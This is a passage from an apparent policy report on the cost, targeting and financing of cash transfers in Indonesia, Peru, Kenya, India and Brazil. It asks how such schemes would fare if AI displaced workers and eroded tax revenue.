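With ρ at 3, an extra dollar counts eight times as much for someone with half the income. The best programmes by this measure paid only 19% of the population in Indonesia and 18% in Peru. They left out more than half of the households below the study's poverty lines, because larger payments to the very poorest outweighed the loss to those who got nothing. Both programmes did much better than a universal payment from the same budget, and the broad conclusion held with ρ at 1 or 5. Scrapping the targeting system would save little, since it cost only 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

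Supporters of universal payments would dispute the assumption of a fixed budget. Hanna and Olken acknowledge that voters may accept higher taxes for a programme that pays them too. In the example country, the targeted scheme that reaches 80% of the poor pays an average of $8 a month per poor person, including those it misses. Giving everyone $8 a month would cost 3.2% of GDP, so the universal budget would have to be 60% to 80% larger to do as much for the average poor person. Household surveys can't show whether voters would agree to that increase.

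Some of the money paid to better-off people also comes back in tax. Suppose the example country funded its universal $10 a month by raising consumption taxes by 5.7 cents per dollar spent. Everyone would receive $120 a year, but someone who spends $600 a year would pay $34 more in tax, while someone who spends $10,000 would pay $571 more. The transfer would therefore redistribute money even though it went to everyone. But a government could do more for the poor by raising the same tax and targeting the payments. It also can't easily recover the benefit through income tax. Jensen found that 79% of workers in Peru earn too little to owe any, and the share in Indonesia is even higher.

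Universal payments also treat similar households alike, a kind of fairness that the well-being formula leaves out. When inclusion errors in Hanna and Olken's simulations were around 30% to 40%, households with similar incomes were treated differently about 30% of the time in Indonesia and 20% in Peru. People who lose out can't check whether an official has cheated them, because governments keep the eligibility formula secret to stop people gaming it. As Colombia's formula became known, suspiciously many households scored just below the cut-off. With a universal payment, everyone knows how much they should get. India's 2017 proposal for a basic income was based partly on the number of poor people whom existing schemes missed.

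The argument for targeting is weakest where nearly everyone is poor. In some of the poorest countries in the 34-country study, a universal payment that cuts extreme poverty to 1% costs little more than the best targeted scheme. A middle-income country where few people are poor would waste much more by paying everyone.

### People who have only just become poor

If AI puts a bank clerk out of work, a list of the long-term poor probably won't include her. She still has a fridge, a tiled floor and a secondary school certificate, so the formula predicts that she is comfortable. Indonesia and Peru repeat their door-to-door surveys about every three years, so even a formula that took lost income into account might not reflect hers until long after her savings had run out.

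Lists of poor households go out of date quickly even without a new technology. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes research in Burkina Faso in which a proxy means test initially identified poor households better than community selection did. After one year, community selection was more accurate. Communities had given weight to characteristics that predicted who would be poor later.

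That advantage might not help the clerk. In the Indonesian experiment, villagers ranked people by what they could earn and tended to place educated people higher than their income justified. This makes sense when an educated person can soon find another office job. If those jobs have disappeared because of AI, the clerk's neighbours may keep ranking her as well-off for some time.

Letting people apply would help direct transfers to poorer households. In another Indonesian experiment, Hanna, Olken and their colleagues required households to apply before an official ran the proxy means test. Applying took about three hours, which discouraged many better-off people who expected to fail. Recipients were about 20% poorer than those whom the government enrolled automatically. An open application office would also let newly poor people apply between surveys, but the test would have to count a recent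 job loss as well as possessions such as a fridge.

The state already has wage records for formal workers, so it could pay those who drop off the payroll a share of their old salary for a few months. In the example country, paying half their salary for six months would cost a total of 1.1% of GDP if every job that AI can already automate disappeared. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.1% of GDP a year, far less than any of the mass transfers above.

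When the bank clerk loses her income, other people may lose income too. She may dismiss her cleaner, stop buying lunch from a stall, or open her own stall and take customers from the existing one. Payroll records wouldn't identify these people because they were never on a payroll. A universal payment would reach all of them without anyone having to trace the effects of the bank's decision, and a child benefit would reach those with children. Where AI is changing who is poor, this is a stronger reason for broad payments than the small saving on surveys.

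### Identity and payment systems

A universal transfer needs a list on which each person appears once. Most lower-income countries didn't have such a list when Hanna and Olken wrote. India was building one through Aadhaar, which gives each resident a number tied to fingerprints and other biometric data. Many people also had no bank account or postal address, which made it hard to pay them. Kenya's M-Pesa, which lets people receive and spend money by mobile phone, solves much of this problem where people have phones and agents have cash.

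Once these systems exist, delivery is cheap. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* puts the cost of mass registration at about $1 to $3 a household, with Brazil's household register at about $2. A full proxy means questionnaire costs more, typically about $8 in Africa. Payment providers often charge 1% to 3% of the amount they deliver.

If the example country has 20 million households, registering them all would cost $20 million to $60 million. Using the longer questionnaire would cost about $160 million, or 0.05% of GDP. Payment fees on the universal transfer would total $120 million to $360 million a year. These figures don't include the cost of building an identity system or a payment network, which a country without them would have to do first.

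Information, as well as equipment, can help benefits reach eligible people. In an Indonesian subsidised rice programme, mailing identification cards to eligible households raised the amount of rice they received by 26%. In the comparison group, village heads had the same lists of eligible people, but those people had no card to show.

### What cash did in Kenyan villages

Supporters of cash transfers often argue that some of the cost comes back because recipients spend the money locally. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment across 653 villages in western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022, *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*). One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.

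The researchers randomised twice so that they could measure effects on neighbours as well as recipients. They first randomly assigned groups of villages to a high or low concentration of cash. They then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in high-concentration groups and one-third of those in low-concentration groups, and GiveDirectly paid the households there that lived under thatched roofs. In the twelve months when payments were highest, they were worth about 16% of the paid villages' annual output.

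Recipients spent most of the money, largely in local shops. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50, a ratio economists call a multiplier. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, which the researchers suggest is because businesses had spare capacity. The average non-farm business had fewer than two customers an hour, so a shopkeeper could sell more without hiring anyone.

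The multiplier has a standard error of 1.4, so the true figure could plausibly be below 1. The researchers also had little data from the first nine months after payment. When they left that period out, one version of the estimate fell to 2.1 and the other to 1.4. The finding that prices barely rose is much more precise.

The benefits may last. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that recipients were spending about 12% more than comparable households up to seven years later, though the full results are still unpublished.

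A second Kenyan trial is closer to a basic income. It covers 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya*. Some villages get monthly payments for twelve years, some got them for two years, and others received a lump sum. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the main results so far, which cover roughly the first two years. People in the villages promised twelve years of payments started more businesses, and those businesses earned more. They didn't work less overall, but some moved from wage jobs to self-employment.

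Lump sums did at least as well as the long-term payments. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects, even though those villages had by then received as much money as villages promised twelve years of payments. Banerjee and colleagues think people invest more when they can count on future income or receive enough cash at once for a large purchase. If so, a monthly transfer will do less for the economy if people expect the government to cancel it at the next budget crisis.

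J-PAL reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the trial's small payments reduced hunger and improved mental well-being but did not fully replace lost income. Their effect on prices is less clear than in the first experiment. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*, the price estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise or fall.

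### Why tax-funded transfers may do less for growth

Both trials brought money into Kenyan villages from donors elsewhere. A government that pays for a transfer with domestic taxes takes the money from other people in the same economy, who then spend less. In the first Kenyan experiment, recipients spent an estimated 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months. If taxpayers would have spent 80 cents of that dollar, total spending rises by only 13 cents at first. Egger and colleagues describe their result as the effect of a purely external transfer.

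The first experiment's payments came to less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, too little to move the exchange rate or worry the central bank. A national transfer worth 4% of GDP could do both, particularly if recipients bought many imported goods. Village shops may also have less spare capacity when every village in the country gets cash at once. Research in Brazil has found that largely tax-funded transfers boost local economies, but it doesn't subtract the effect of the taxes.

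The effect on local spending depends partly on where the tax comes from. Taxing profit that a foreign company would otherwise have sent abroad would reduce local spending very little, so the result might look more like the Kenyan trials. Raising VAT would take back some of the money from the vegetable sellers the government was paying.

Even with a multiplier of 2.5, a state that collected 15% of the extra output in tax would recover about 38 cents of each dollar transferred. In the Kenyan villages, taxes paid by local businesses rose by only about 4 cents per dollar. A ministry should therefore budget for the full cost and not rely on extra tax revenue from growth.

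### The cost of ending extreme poverty

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that reducing extreme poverty to 1% of the world's population would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world GDP. It uses an older poverty line of $2.15 a day at 2017 prices. In the 34 countries with detailed data, which have 76% of the world's extremely poor people, reducing the rate to 1% in each country would cost $211 billion. Using the newer $3 line raises that cost by 64%.

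If governments knew exactly how much each poor household needed to reach the line, they could pay just that amount, and the same improvement in the 34 countries would cost $52 billion. Targeting by proxies costs four times as much because much of the money goes to people who need less than they receive, or nothing. Paying everyone in those countries the full $2.15 a day would cost about five times as much as targeting by proxies.

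The $211 billion scheme adjusts each payment to the household's predicted need. Paying every eligible person in a country the same amount is simpler but costs 39% more. The payments also have to be large. Many existing programmes raise poor households' consumption by about 20%, which lifts few people over the poverty line no matter how many households the programmes reach.

The ILO measures gaps in social protection by the basic benefits a country lacks, such as support for children, old people and the unemployed, rather than by a poverty line. One set of ILO simulations, reported by UNICEF (2017), put the cost of a universal child benefit at 1.7% to 3.4% of GDP in a sample of sub-Saharan African countries. That money would go to rich children as well as poor ones and leave many families below the poverty line. A worldwide total of such benefits would also include countries with almost no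 extreme poverty but millions of children and old people without coverage. An estimate of the social protection gap can therefore be much larger than $304 billion without contradicting it.

The cost is small relative to world GDP but large for the poorest countries. Across the 34 countries, cutting extreme poverty to 1% would cost an average of 16% of each country's own GDP, which is more than the example country's total tax revenue. Foreign aid to those countries averaged 7% of GDP in 2023. If tax revenue grew as fast as it did in 18 countries during the twentieth century, raising an extra 16% of GDP would take more than 90 years.

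## What India's cash transfers cost and how they were paid for

Over the past decade, India's national and state governments have introduced two kinds of cash transfer: a national payment to farmers and a series of state payments to women. Each kind cost roughly half of 1% of GDP. The most ambitious plan, a near-universal basic income, was never introduced.

| Scheme or proposal | Payment | Who gets it | Yearly cost | Source of money |
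|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income (proposed 2017) | Rs 7,620 a person a year | 75% of the population | 4.9% of GDP | Existing subsidies and schemes |
| PM-KISAN (2020-21) | Rs 6,000 a family a year | Up to 145 million farming households | Rs 750 billion, 0.4% of GDP | National budget |
| State payments to women (2025-26) | Rs 833 to 2,500 a month | About 118 million women | Rs 1.68 trillion, about 0.5% of GDP | State revenue and borrowing |
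| Growth dividend (proposed 2020) | About Rs 120 a person a month | Everyone | Rs 1.9 trillion, 1% of GDP | General taxation |

India's budget year runs from April to March, so 2024-25 ended in March 2025. Indian headlines use lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million) for numbers of people and sums of money.

### The basic income that stayed on paper

India's finance ministry included a chapter on universal basic income in its annual *Economic Survey 2016-17* (2017). The ministry's economists started from the poverty line, which was Rs 893 a month in 2011-12. Ending poverty completely looked too expensive, so they aimed to leave only 0.45% of Indians below the line. Someone poorer than all but 0.45% of Indians needed another Rs 5,400 a year to reach it, or Rs 7,620 in 2016-17 prices.

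They then assumed that a quarter of the population would not receive the payment, so the cost came to 4.9% of GDP. This implies a GDP per person of about Rs 117,000. On the same figures, paying everyone would have cost 6.5% of GDP. The economists also calculated that if the poorest people's real incomes had grown by about 2% a year since 2011-12, a payment of Rs 6,540 would have been enough, at a cost of 4.2% of GDP.

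The chapter suggests several ways to keep better-off people out. The government could exclude anyone with a car or an air conditioner, ask the rich to give up the payment, publish the names of recipients, or make people verify themselves so often that the rich wouldn't bother. It isn't clear that any of these would exclude a quarter of the population, so the 4.9% estimate is optimistic.

The proposal was meant to replace existing programmes, but the ministry only listed candidates and never chose among them. Benefits that went mainly to the middle class, such as income tax exemptions and subsidised cooking gas, cost 1.05% of GDP. Subsidies, mostly for food, fertiliser and petroleum, cost 2.07%, and the ten largest other schemes cost 1.38%. Abolishing all of these would have freed at most 4.5% of GDP, since some items are counted twice. That is less than the proposal's cost of 4.9%, and it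 would have meant ending subsidised food for the poor.

The ministry did have evidence that existing schemes sent too little money to the poorest districts. The districts with the highest poverty rates, which together held 40% of India's poor, received less than 40% of the money from each of six big welfare schemes, and less than 25% for school meals and sanitation.

A smaller option was to pay women and girls Rs 3,240 each a year. The ministry estimated that this would cost a little over 1% of GDP, about as much as the middle-class benefits. On the ministry's own figures, the cost is about 1.3% of GDP unless a quarter of women are also excluded.

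The ministry's main worry was that a basic income would be added to existing programmes and so be unaffordable. Governments later added cash transfers without removing much else, but they kept the payments far smaller than a basic income.

### The payment to farmers

The southern state of Telangana began paying farmers Rs 4,000 an acre in early 2018. The national government followed that December with PM-KISAN, which pays farming families Rs 6,000 a year. Ghatak and Muralidharan (2020), in *An Inclusive Growth Dividend*, call it probably the largest income transfer scheme in the world at the time. PM-KISAN first covered families with up to two hectares of land, and the government extended it to farmers with larger holdings after winning re-election in 2019.

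The budget estimate for 2019-20 was Rs 872 billion, almost exactly the cost of paying all 145 million target households. The estimate for 2020-21 was Rs 750 billion, enough for 125 million. The budget for a new transfer can therefore be far too high or too low in its first years, because officials don't yet know how many people will qualify and enrol.

The government paid for PM-KISAN from the national budget without closing another scheme. Ghatak and Muralidharan see this as the reason such payments succeeded politically where the basic income had not. Spending extra money on cash transfers provokes less opposition than taking away a subsidy. The drawback is that PM-KISAN goes only to people with land, so landless labourers, who are often poorer, get nothing.

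### The spread of payments to women

In 2020 the north-eastern state of Assam introduced the first of the current state payments to women, according to IDS. Two states had such schemes in 2022-23, and twelve had them by 2025-26 (Rediff, *12 states to spend Rs 1.68L cr on women's cash schemes*, 2025). Singh (2025) puts their combined cost at Rs 1.68 trillion in *State of State Finances*, an annual review from the Delhi think tank PRS Legislative Research. The payments reach about 118 million women (The India Forum, *Making Unconditional Cash Transfers Gender Transformative*, 2026). That works out at just under Rs 1,200 a month each, within the reported range of Rs 833 to Rs 2,500 (Tyagi, *THE STATE OF WELFARE*, 2026).

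The cost of cash transfers varies widely between states. The finance ministry's Economic Survey for 2025-26 cites a range of 0.19% to 1.25% of a state's GDP and 0.68% to 8.26% of its budget, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Economic Survey Flags Fiscal Strain on States from Cash Transfers* (2026). These figures come from research by the academic Chandrika Singh, who also looked at how much the payments matter to recipients. ThePrint reports that in seven states they were worth 11% to 24% of the monthly income of women in casual labour.

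Madhya Pradesh and Karnataka, governed by rival parties, both began paying cash transfers in 2023, at Rs 1,000 and Rs 2,000 a month. Neither state had a windfall to spend. India merged most national and state consumption taxes into a single goods and services tax in 2017, and Singh lists both states among those whose revenue from these taxes fell most relative to their GDP. Maharashtra, which started in 2024, had more room to borrow because it was one of only three states whose debt was within the recommended limit of 20% of GDP.

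### Where the states found the money

Most money in a state budget is interchangeable, so nobody can trace a particular payment to a particular tax or loan. But state accounts show what else changed as the transfers grew.

First, states borrowed more. Six of the twelve states expected a revenue deficit in 2025-26, meaning they planned to borrow for running costs such as salaries and transfers as well as for roads and schools. Across all states, the revenue deficit rose from 0.4% of GDP to 0.7% in 2024-25, and debt was about 28.1% of GDP, according to Deccan Herald.

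Transfers to women can't explain all of this. Vajiram and Ravi's *State Finances 2024-25 Report, Fiscal Deficit, Revenue Balance* lists 14 states whose overall deficits grew substantially that year, including Karnataka, Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra. Only 12 states pay women, so the deficits of at least two of the 14 must have grown for other reasons.

States also had little they could cut quickly, because salaries, pensions, interest and subsidies took 62% of their revenue in 2023-24. Investment is easier to postpone, and the national government helped fund it with 50-year, interest-free loans that states must spend on investment. These loans grew from about Rs 120 billion in 2020-21 to a planned Rs 1.5 trillion in 2025-26, nearly as much as the twelve states planned to pay women.

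A state can't give the loan money to women, but it can use the loan to build a road and spend its own revenue on the transfer. The loans funded 2.9% of state investment in 2020-21 and 19% in 2024-25. Total investment stayed at around 2.4% of GDP, according to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Flags 'Unconditional Cash Transfers' as State Deficits Rise*, while Singh finds that investment from the states' own money was flat. So the transfers did not visibly shrink investment, but they may have used up money that would otherwise have increased it.

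This explanation fits some states better than others. The loans covered 48% of investment in West Bengal, one of the biggest spenders on payments to women, but only 17% in Madhya Pradesh, 10% in Maharashtra and 9% in Karnataka. The national government has also attached more conditions to the loans. States could choose how to invest 80% of the money in 2022-23, but only 38% in 2025-26.

### How Maharashtra paid first and checked later

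Maharashtra launched its scheme, Ladki Bahin ("beloved sister"), in June 2024, offering Rs 1,500 a month to eligible women aged 21 to 65. Governance Now's *CAG flags major fiscal lapses in Maharashtra* (2026) reports what the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, found in the 2024-25 accounts.

The state assembly approved Rs 262 billion for the scheme during the year through supplementary requests, and officials moved another Rs 35 billion from a separate scheme for girls. Together, these sums made up all but about Rs 23 million of the grant, so the original budget had set aside almost nothing. The department spent Rs 332 billion, about Rs 35 billion more than its grant, and gave no specific reason for the excess.

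It also moved Rs 156 billion into deposit accounts between January and March 2025 instead of using it immediately. The year's recorded spending may therefore overstate what women had received by the end of March. The auditor objected that these practices weakened the legislature's control over public money.

In the same accounts, the auditor found Rs 283 billion of borrowing that the state had left out of its budget documents, according to Prokerala's *CAG flags surge in Maha's off-budget borrowings to Rs 28,325 crore* (2026). A state road company borrowed most of it, with government guarantees. The loans didn't pay for Ladki Bahin, but leaving them out made Maharashtra's published debt too low a figure for judging whether the state could afford the scheme.

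Paying about 24 million women Rs 1,500 a month costs roughly Rs 430 billion a year. The state reduced some women's payments in April 2025, Rediff reports, and in August began requiring every recipient to complete an electronic identity check.

Newspapers disagreed about the result of the verification. *92 Lakh Names Dropped From Maharashtra's Ladki Bahin Yojana After Verification* (Sam, July 2026) reported that the state had removed more than 9.2 million women. *Majhi Ladki Bahin Yojana Verification* (Adnal, 2026) put the number remaining at 14.8 million. The department responsible called the reports of 9.2 million removals baseless, according to Prokerala's *Ladki Bahin scheme* (2026). The department said that over 6 million applicants had not completed the identity check, about 1.5 million had incomes above the limit and about 500,000 owned a four-wheeled vehicle.

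Those three groups add up to about 8 million. Pudhari News, a Marathi newspaper, gives a similar count, with 8.07 million women ruled ineligible and 16.63 million still on the roll. By that count, Maharashtra dropped a third of its enrolled women within about two years, though no fall in its tax base had forced it to.

### How much direct payment saves

Indian governments often claim large savings from direct benefit transfer, which sends money to bank accounts linked to identity numbers. The easiest way to estimate these savings is to multiply the number of names removed by the benefit, but the total may include money withheld from people who still qualify. Removing 8.07 million women from Ladki Bahin saves about Rs 145 billion a year, but three-quarters of them had failed to complete a check. Some had probably died, moved or enrolled twice, but others may have been poor women who couldn't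 get the check to work. The 2 million with high incomes or vehicles account for only about Rs 36 billion of the saving.

The state certainly paid some people it shouldn't have. Hindustan Times' *₹9,605 cr was paid to ineligible beneficiaries of Ladki Bahin scheme* (2026) puts these payments at Rs 96 billion, using data released under India's right-to-information law. If that figure counts everyone who missed the identity check as ineligible, it has the same flaw. For a fair estimate, officials would need to visit a sample of the women removed and check whether they were eligible.

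Independent evidence is mixed. Ghatak and Muralidharan cite an experiment in India's rural jobs programme in which better administration reduced leakage and payment delays, and rural poverty fell substantially. Much of the gain went to workers, so not all of it would appear as a budget saving.

They are more doubtful about replacing goods with cash. After studying attempts to do so, they concluded that delivery problems were serious enough to rule out making the change compulsory. In a Maharashtra study, only about a quarter of people given the choice took cash instead of subsidised grain. If a ministry funded a transfer by ending food subsidies, many recipients would probably consider themselves worse off.

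### The argument over "freebies"

Critics call the payments to women freebies and say politicians use them to buy votes. The timing of Maharashtra's scheme helps their case. It started paying a few months before the 2024 state election, and many people credit it with helping the ruling alliance win, as Scroll.in's *Maharashtra’s Ladki Bahin scheme could put a strain on state’s finances* (2026) notes.

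The finance ministry argues in its 2025-26 Economic Survey that investment would raise incomes and productivity more than open-ended transfers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cash Transfers Widening Fiscal Deficits Of State Governments*. It also wants states to attach health, education and skills conditions to the transfers, as Down To Earth's *Economic Survey 2026* reports. In Maharashtra, where the women's welfare budget grew from Rs 2.6 billion to Rs 336 billion, the auditor was similarly concerned that populist schemes were displacing development spending, according to Pradesh Today's *महाराष्ट्र* (2026).

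Supporters answer that the transfers work. Kumar (2025), in *Cash Transfers as an Instrument for Poverty Alleviation and Women's Empowerment*, points to early evidence of better household spending, more saving and more say for women at home. Research in five states, described by The India Forum, found no sign that the payments discourage women from taking jobs. Ghosh and Shagishna K (2026), in a paper for the prime minister's economic advisory council, report results in line with international evidence that transfers to women do more for development than transfers that ignore gender. They still recommend better targeting and linking the transfers to outcomes such as child nutrition.

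Much of this evidence doesn't answer the finance ministry's objection, because showing that women spend the money well doesn't show that it does more good than a road or a clinic. But the objection depends on the return from the projects that states would have built with the money, and a badly planned road could easily be worth less than cash. The complaint about rushed and unbudgeted spending is stronger, because the auditor's figures support it whatever the payments achieve.

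### A small payment tied to GDP

Ghatak and Muralidharan propose an "inclusive growth dividend" as a compromise. Every citizen would get 1% of GDP per person, paid monthly, with children's money going to their mothers. In 2020 that would have been about Rs 120 a month per person and Rs 1.9 trillion a year in total, two and a half times the PM-KISAN budget. If the dividend absorbed PM-KISAN, the extra cost would be about 0.6% of GDP.

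A transfer of Rs 120 a month would raise consumption by an estimated 16% for the poorest twentieth of rural Indians and 1% for the richest twentieth of city dwellers, though it would not end anyone's poverty. If even this cost too much at first, the government could start by paying everyone in the poorest fifth of districts, which would cost 0.2% of GDP.

Tying the payment to GDP prevents governments from letting inflation erode it. India's national old-age pension was Rs 200 a month in 2006 and stayed there for more than a decade while prices rose. The link also limits what politicians can promise, provided they calculate the cost correctly. NCAER's *An inclusive strategy for India to revive its economic growth* suggests doubling the dividend to Rs 12,000 per citizen a year for 2% of GDP. But the PM-KISAN payment it would double goes to each household, and paying Rs 12,000 to each citizen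 would have cost about 8% of GDP.

Linking the dividend to GDP protects the budget when the whole economy shrinks, but not when GDP holds up while taxes fall, which is the danger with AI. In the example country, a dividend of 1% of GDP would give each person $30 a year and take 6.7% of tax revenue. If half of formal wages disappeared and the state could tax none of the resulting profit, the dividend would still cost $3 billion, but that would be 7.9% of the reduced tax revenue. Tying the dividend to tax revenue instead would protect the budget, but recipients would lose money just as jobs were disappearing.

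### What growth made possible

India added these transfers while government revenue was rising quickly. The national government's receipts, excluding borrowing, grew by 12.8% in 2024-25, helped by tax growth and a larger payment from the central bank's surplus, according to the Reserve Bank of India's assessment, *Union Budget 2025-26*. State revenue grew by an average of 9.2% a year between 2016-17 and 2024-25. Even the most expensive payments to women, at 8.26% of a state's budget, cost less than one average year's growth in revenue. A state could introduce one by keeping other spending flat for a year, without cutting it. However, some of the revenue growth was inflation, and interest payments rose even faster, by 10% a year.

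The pandemic was the closest India came in this period to a sudden loss of revenue. States' receipts from the goods and services tax fell from 2.5% of GDP to 2.3% in 2020-21. The national government let states borrow up to 5% of their own GDP instead of 3%, and their debt rose from 27% of national GDP to 31%. Borrowing was a sensible response to a temporary fall, and tax receipts recovered, but it can't replace a tax base that keeps shrinking. Hardly any states were making cash transfers to women at the time, so the pandemic didn't test whether states would protect those payments when revenue fell.

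Indian states also had support from the national government, which provided about two-fifths of their revenue in 2023-24. When the states gave up their own consumption taxes in 2017, the national government guaranteed that the replacement revenue would grow 14% a year and covered shortfalls until June 2022.

Cash transfers to women on India's scale, 0.5% of GDP, would cost the example country $1.5 billion a year. If its tax revenue grew as fast as Indian states' revenue, it would collect about $4 billion more each year and could fund the transfers from the first year's increase. If half of formal wages disappeared instead, it would have to find the $1.5 billion after losing up to $7.2 billion in tax and, unlike an Indian state, would have no higher level of government to cover the gap.

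## What Latin America's cash transfers cost and how they were paid for

India's states introduced their transfers while revenue was growing quickly. Latin American governments have kept theirs going through recessions, a pandemic and the decline of a gas industry, so their experience is better evidence of what happens when governments run short of money.

| Programme | Payment | Who gets it | Yearly cost | Source of money |
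|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsa Família, Brazil (November 2026) | R$784 a family a month on average | 19.1 million families | 1.2% of GDP | General taxation |
| Auxílio Emergencial, Brazil (2020) | R$600 a month, later R$300 | 68 million people | About 4% of GDP | Borrowing |
| Renta Dignidad, Bolivia (2025) | Bs 350 a month | About 1.1 million people aged 60 and over | About 1.5% of GDP | Gas tax and state companies' profits |
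| Old-age pension, Mexico (2027 budget) | 6,200 pesos every two months in 2025 | 13.2 million people aged 65 and over | 1.4% of GDP | General budget, with a constitutional guarantee |

### Bolsa Família and Brazil's spending limit

Bolsa Família pays poor families whose children attend school and have health checks. It began in late 2003, when the government merged several smaller schemes, and for years it cost about 0.5% of GDP, according to BSI Economics' *Brazil*. PortalR3's *Caixa começa a pagar parcela do Bolsa Família de novembro* (2026) reports that it paid 19.1 million families a total of R$15 billion in November 2026. At that rate, it costs R$180 billion a year, or 1.2% of the government's GDP forecast for 2027.

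Most of the growth came from one increase in August 2022, two months before a presidential election, when the government raised the minimum payment to R$600 a family. Both main candidates promised to keep it. The constitution's spending cap at the time was too low to allow this, so Congress amended the constitution that December to let the next government spend R$145 billion more, without adding a new tax to pay for it.

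A 2023 law replaced the cap with a limit that rises each year by inflation plus 70% of real revenue growth, with the real increase kept between 0.6% and 2.5%. *Raio X do Orçamento* (2026), from the lower house's budget office (CONOF), shows that the government's 2027 budget bill used up the whole limit of R$2,576.5 billion. Any extra money for Bolsa Família therefore has to come from other spending under the limit. If AI slowed revenue growth, the limit would grow more slowly too, and that money would be harder to find.

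Bolsa Família's minimum payment stayed at R$600 for three years while prices rose by about 15%, so by late 2026 it bought 13% less. In 2025 the government and Congress took R$7.6 billion from the programme's budget to make room for a student grant and cooking gas vouchers, according to Jornal Panorama Minas. A government senator said the saving came from removing families who didn't qualify. The 2026 budget set aside R$158.6 billion for the programme, Itabira Online reports, and the original 2027 budget bill set aside R$155.8 billion, a cut of about 5% after expected inflation.

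Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that in May 2026 the national confederation of municipalities counted nearly 2 million eligible families who got nothing, mostly, it said, because the programme's funds were shrinking. The confederation represents mayors, who have to deal with the complaints, so it has a reason to overstate the number. If the count is right, paying these families the average November benefit would cost about R$19 billion a year, or 0.13% of GDP.

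Another of Brazil's transfers, by contrast, rises without anyone having to propose an increase. By law, poor people who are old or disabled get one minimum wage a month, and the minimum wage is due to rise by 7.4% in 2027, twice the expected rate of inflation. This benefit already costs 0.98% of GDP.

Brazil's government raised Bolsa Família payments by 15% on 17 September 2026, less than three weeks before a presidential election. The increase was meant to make up for inflation since 2023 and will cost R$27.8 billion up to the end of 2027, according to Erlich (2026) in *Reajuste do Bolsa Família demanda esforço fiscal de R$ 27,8 bilhões*. Seventeen days earlier, the planning minister, Bruno Moretti, had said that no increase was planned (Jornal de Brasília, *Há 17 dias, governo descartava reajuste no Bolsa Família no Orçamento*, 2026).

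Moretti said the budget already had room for the Bolsa Família increase, but the government did not say which areas would lose money, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Reajuste do Bolsa Família vai custar R$ 22,7 bi em 2027* (2026). The increase will cost R$22.7 billion in 2027, about a tenth of the R$222 billion in discretionary ministry spending. The government also raised its forecast of the 2026 deficit before interest to R$90.9 billion, according to Imirante's *Governo acomoda reajuste do Bolsa Família no Orçamento* (2026), although the Bolsa Família increase accounts for only R$5.8 billion of that year's spending.

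Even a transfer funded from general taxation can depend partly on debt. Brazil's constitution bars the government from borrowing more than it spends on capital items unless an absolute majority in Congress agrees. The 2027 budget bill exceeds that limit by R$414 billion, and the spending that depends on the vote includes R$10.4 billion of Bolsa Família's budget.

### How Brazil borrowed to pay 68 million people

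On 9 April 2020, as the pandemic closed shops, Brazil began paying R$600 a month to informal workers, the unemployed and poor families, and R$1,200 to single mothers. The president had signed the law a week earlier.

The government could move this fast because it already had a register of poor households. It automatically checked everyone on that register, including families on Bolsa Família, and moved those who qualified to the higher payment. Everyone else could apply through a phone app or website, and the state bank Caixa opened digital accounts for people who had none. A bank clerk who lost her job to AI could apply through a similar app.

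BSI Economics counts 68 million direct recipients, or 32% of the population. Lara De Arruda, Lazarotto de Andrade and colleagues (2022), in *Auxílio Emergencial*, estimate that the programme reached up to 55.6% of Brazilians, counting recipients' families. Targeting was loose because the programme was rolled out quickly, and by October 2020 about a quarter of recipients were in the better-off half of the population.

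*The Impact of Conditional Cash Transfers on Poverty, Inequality* puts the cost of Brazil's Auxílio Emergencial at about 4% of GDP in 2020, more than eight times that of Bolsa Família that year. Kalichman, Komatsu and Menezes-Filho, in *O Comportamento das Transferências de Renda no Brasil a Cada Trimestre*, credit the programme with stabilising household incomes. Lara De Arruda and colleagues find that poverty and inequality fell below their pre-pandemic levels in 2020, even though the economy shrank by about 4%.

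The payments may also have prevented a much deeper recession. BSI Economics cites an estimate that GDP would have fallen by between 8.4% and 14.8% without them. This implies that each real transferred added between 1.1 and 2.7 reais to output, a range similar to the results from the Kenyan villages. As in Kenya, nobody paid higher taxes that year to fund the transfers.

Congress suspended the main budget rules for the emergency, and gross public debt rose from about 74% of GDP at the end of 2019 to about 87% a year later. The payments accounted for roughly a third of that rise. The rest came from other emergency spending, lost revenue, interest and the fall in GDP.

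The government halved the payment in September 2020 and stopped it in December. It resumed payments in April 2021, with smaller amounts and far fewer recipients, and ended the programme that October. By the national statistics office's measure, the number of Brazilians in poverty rose by 11.6 million in 2021, to 62.5 million. The pandemic was still keeping many people out of work, but the government's permission to borrow freely had expired at the end of the 2020 budget year.

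A government can borrow on this scale for one bad year. In the example country, a transfer of 4% of GDP would add $12 billion to the debt. At 10% interest, the government would still owe $1.2 billion a year in interest, or 2.7% of its tax revenue, after the transfers ended. If AI displaced workers permanently and the government borrowed this much every year for five years, the annual interest would reach $6 billion, enough to give everyone in the country $5 a month.

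### Why Brazil never carried out its basic income law

Brazil has had a basic income law since January 2004. The law, which Senator Eduardo Suplicy had promoted for years, entitles all Brazilians, and foreigners who have lived in the country for at least five years, to an equal, unconditional payment. The payment is supposed to cover minimum spending on food, education and health.

But the law sets no amount or deadline for the payment and specifies no tax to fund it. It lets the government introduce the payment in stages, starting with the neediest people, and choose an amount the budget can afford. The day after signing it, President Lula signed the law establishing Bolsa Família, which could be counted as the first stage. Successive governments could then say they were making progress without ever moving to the second stage.

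In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had failed to carry out the law and ordered it to set a benefit amount starting in 2022, but only for people in poverty or extreme poverty. The government responded by renaming and enlarging Bolsa Família, and Congress amended the constitution to include a right to a basic family income, again only for people in need.

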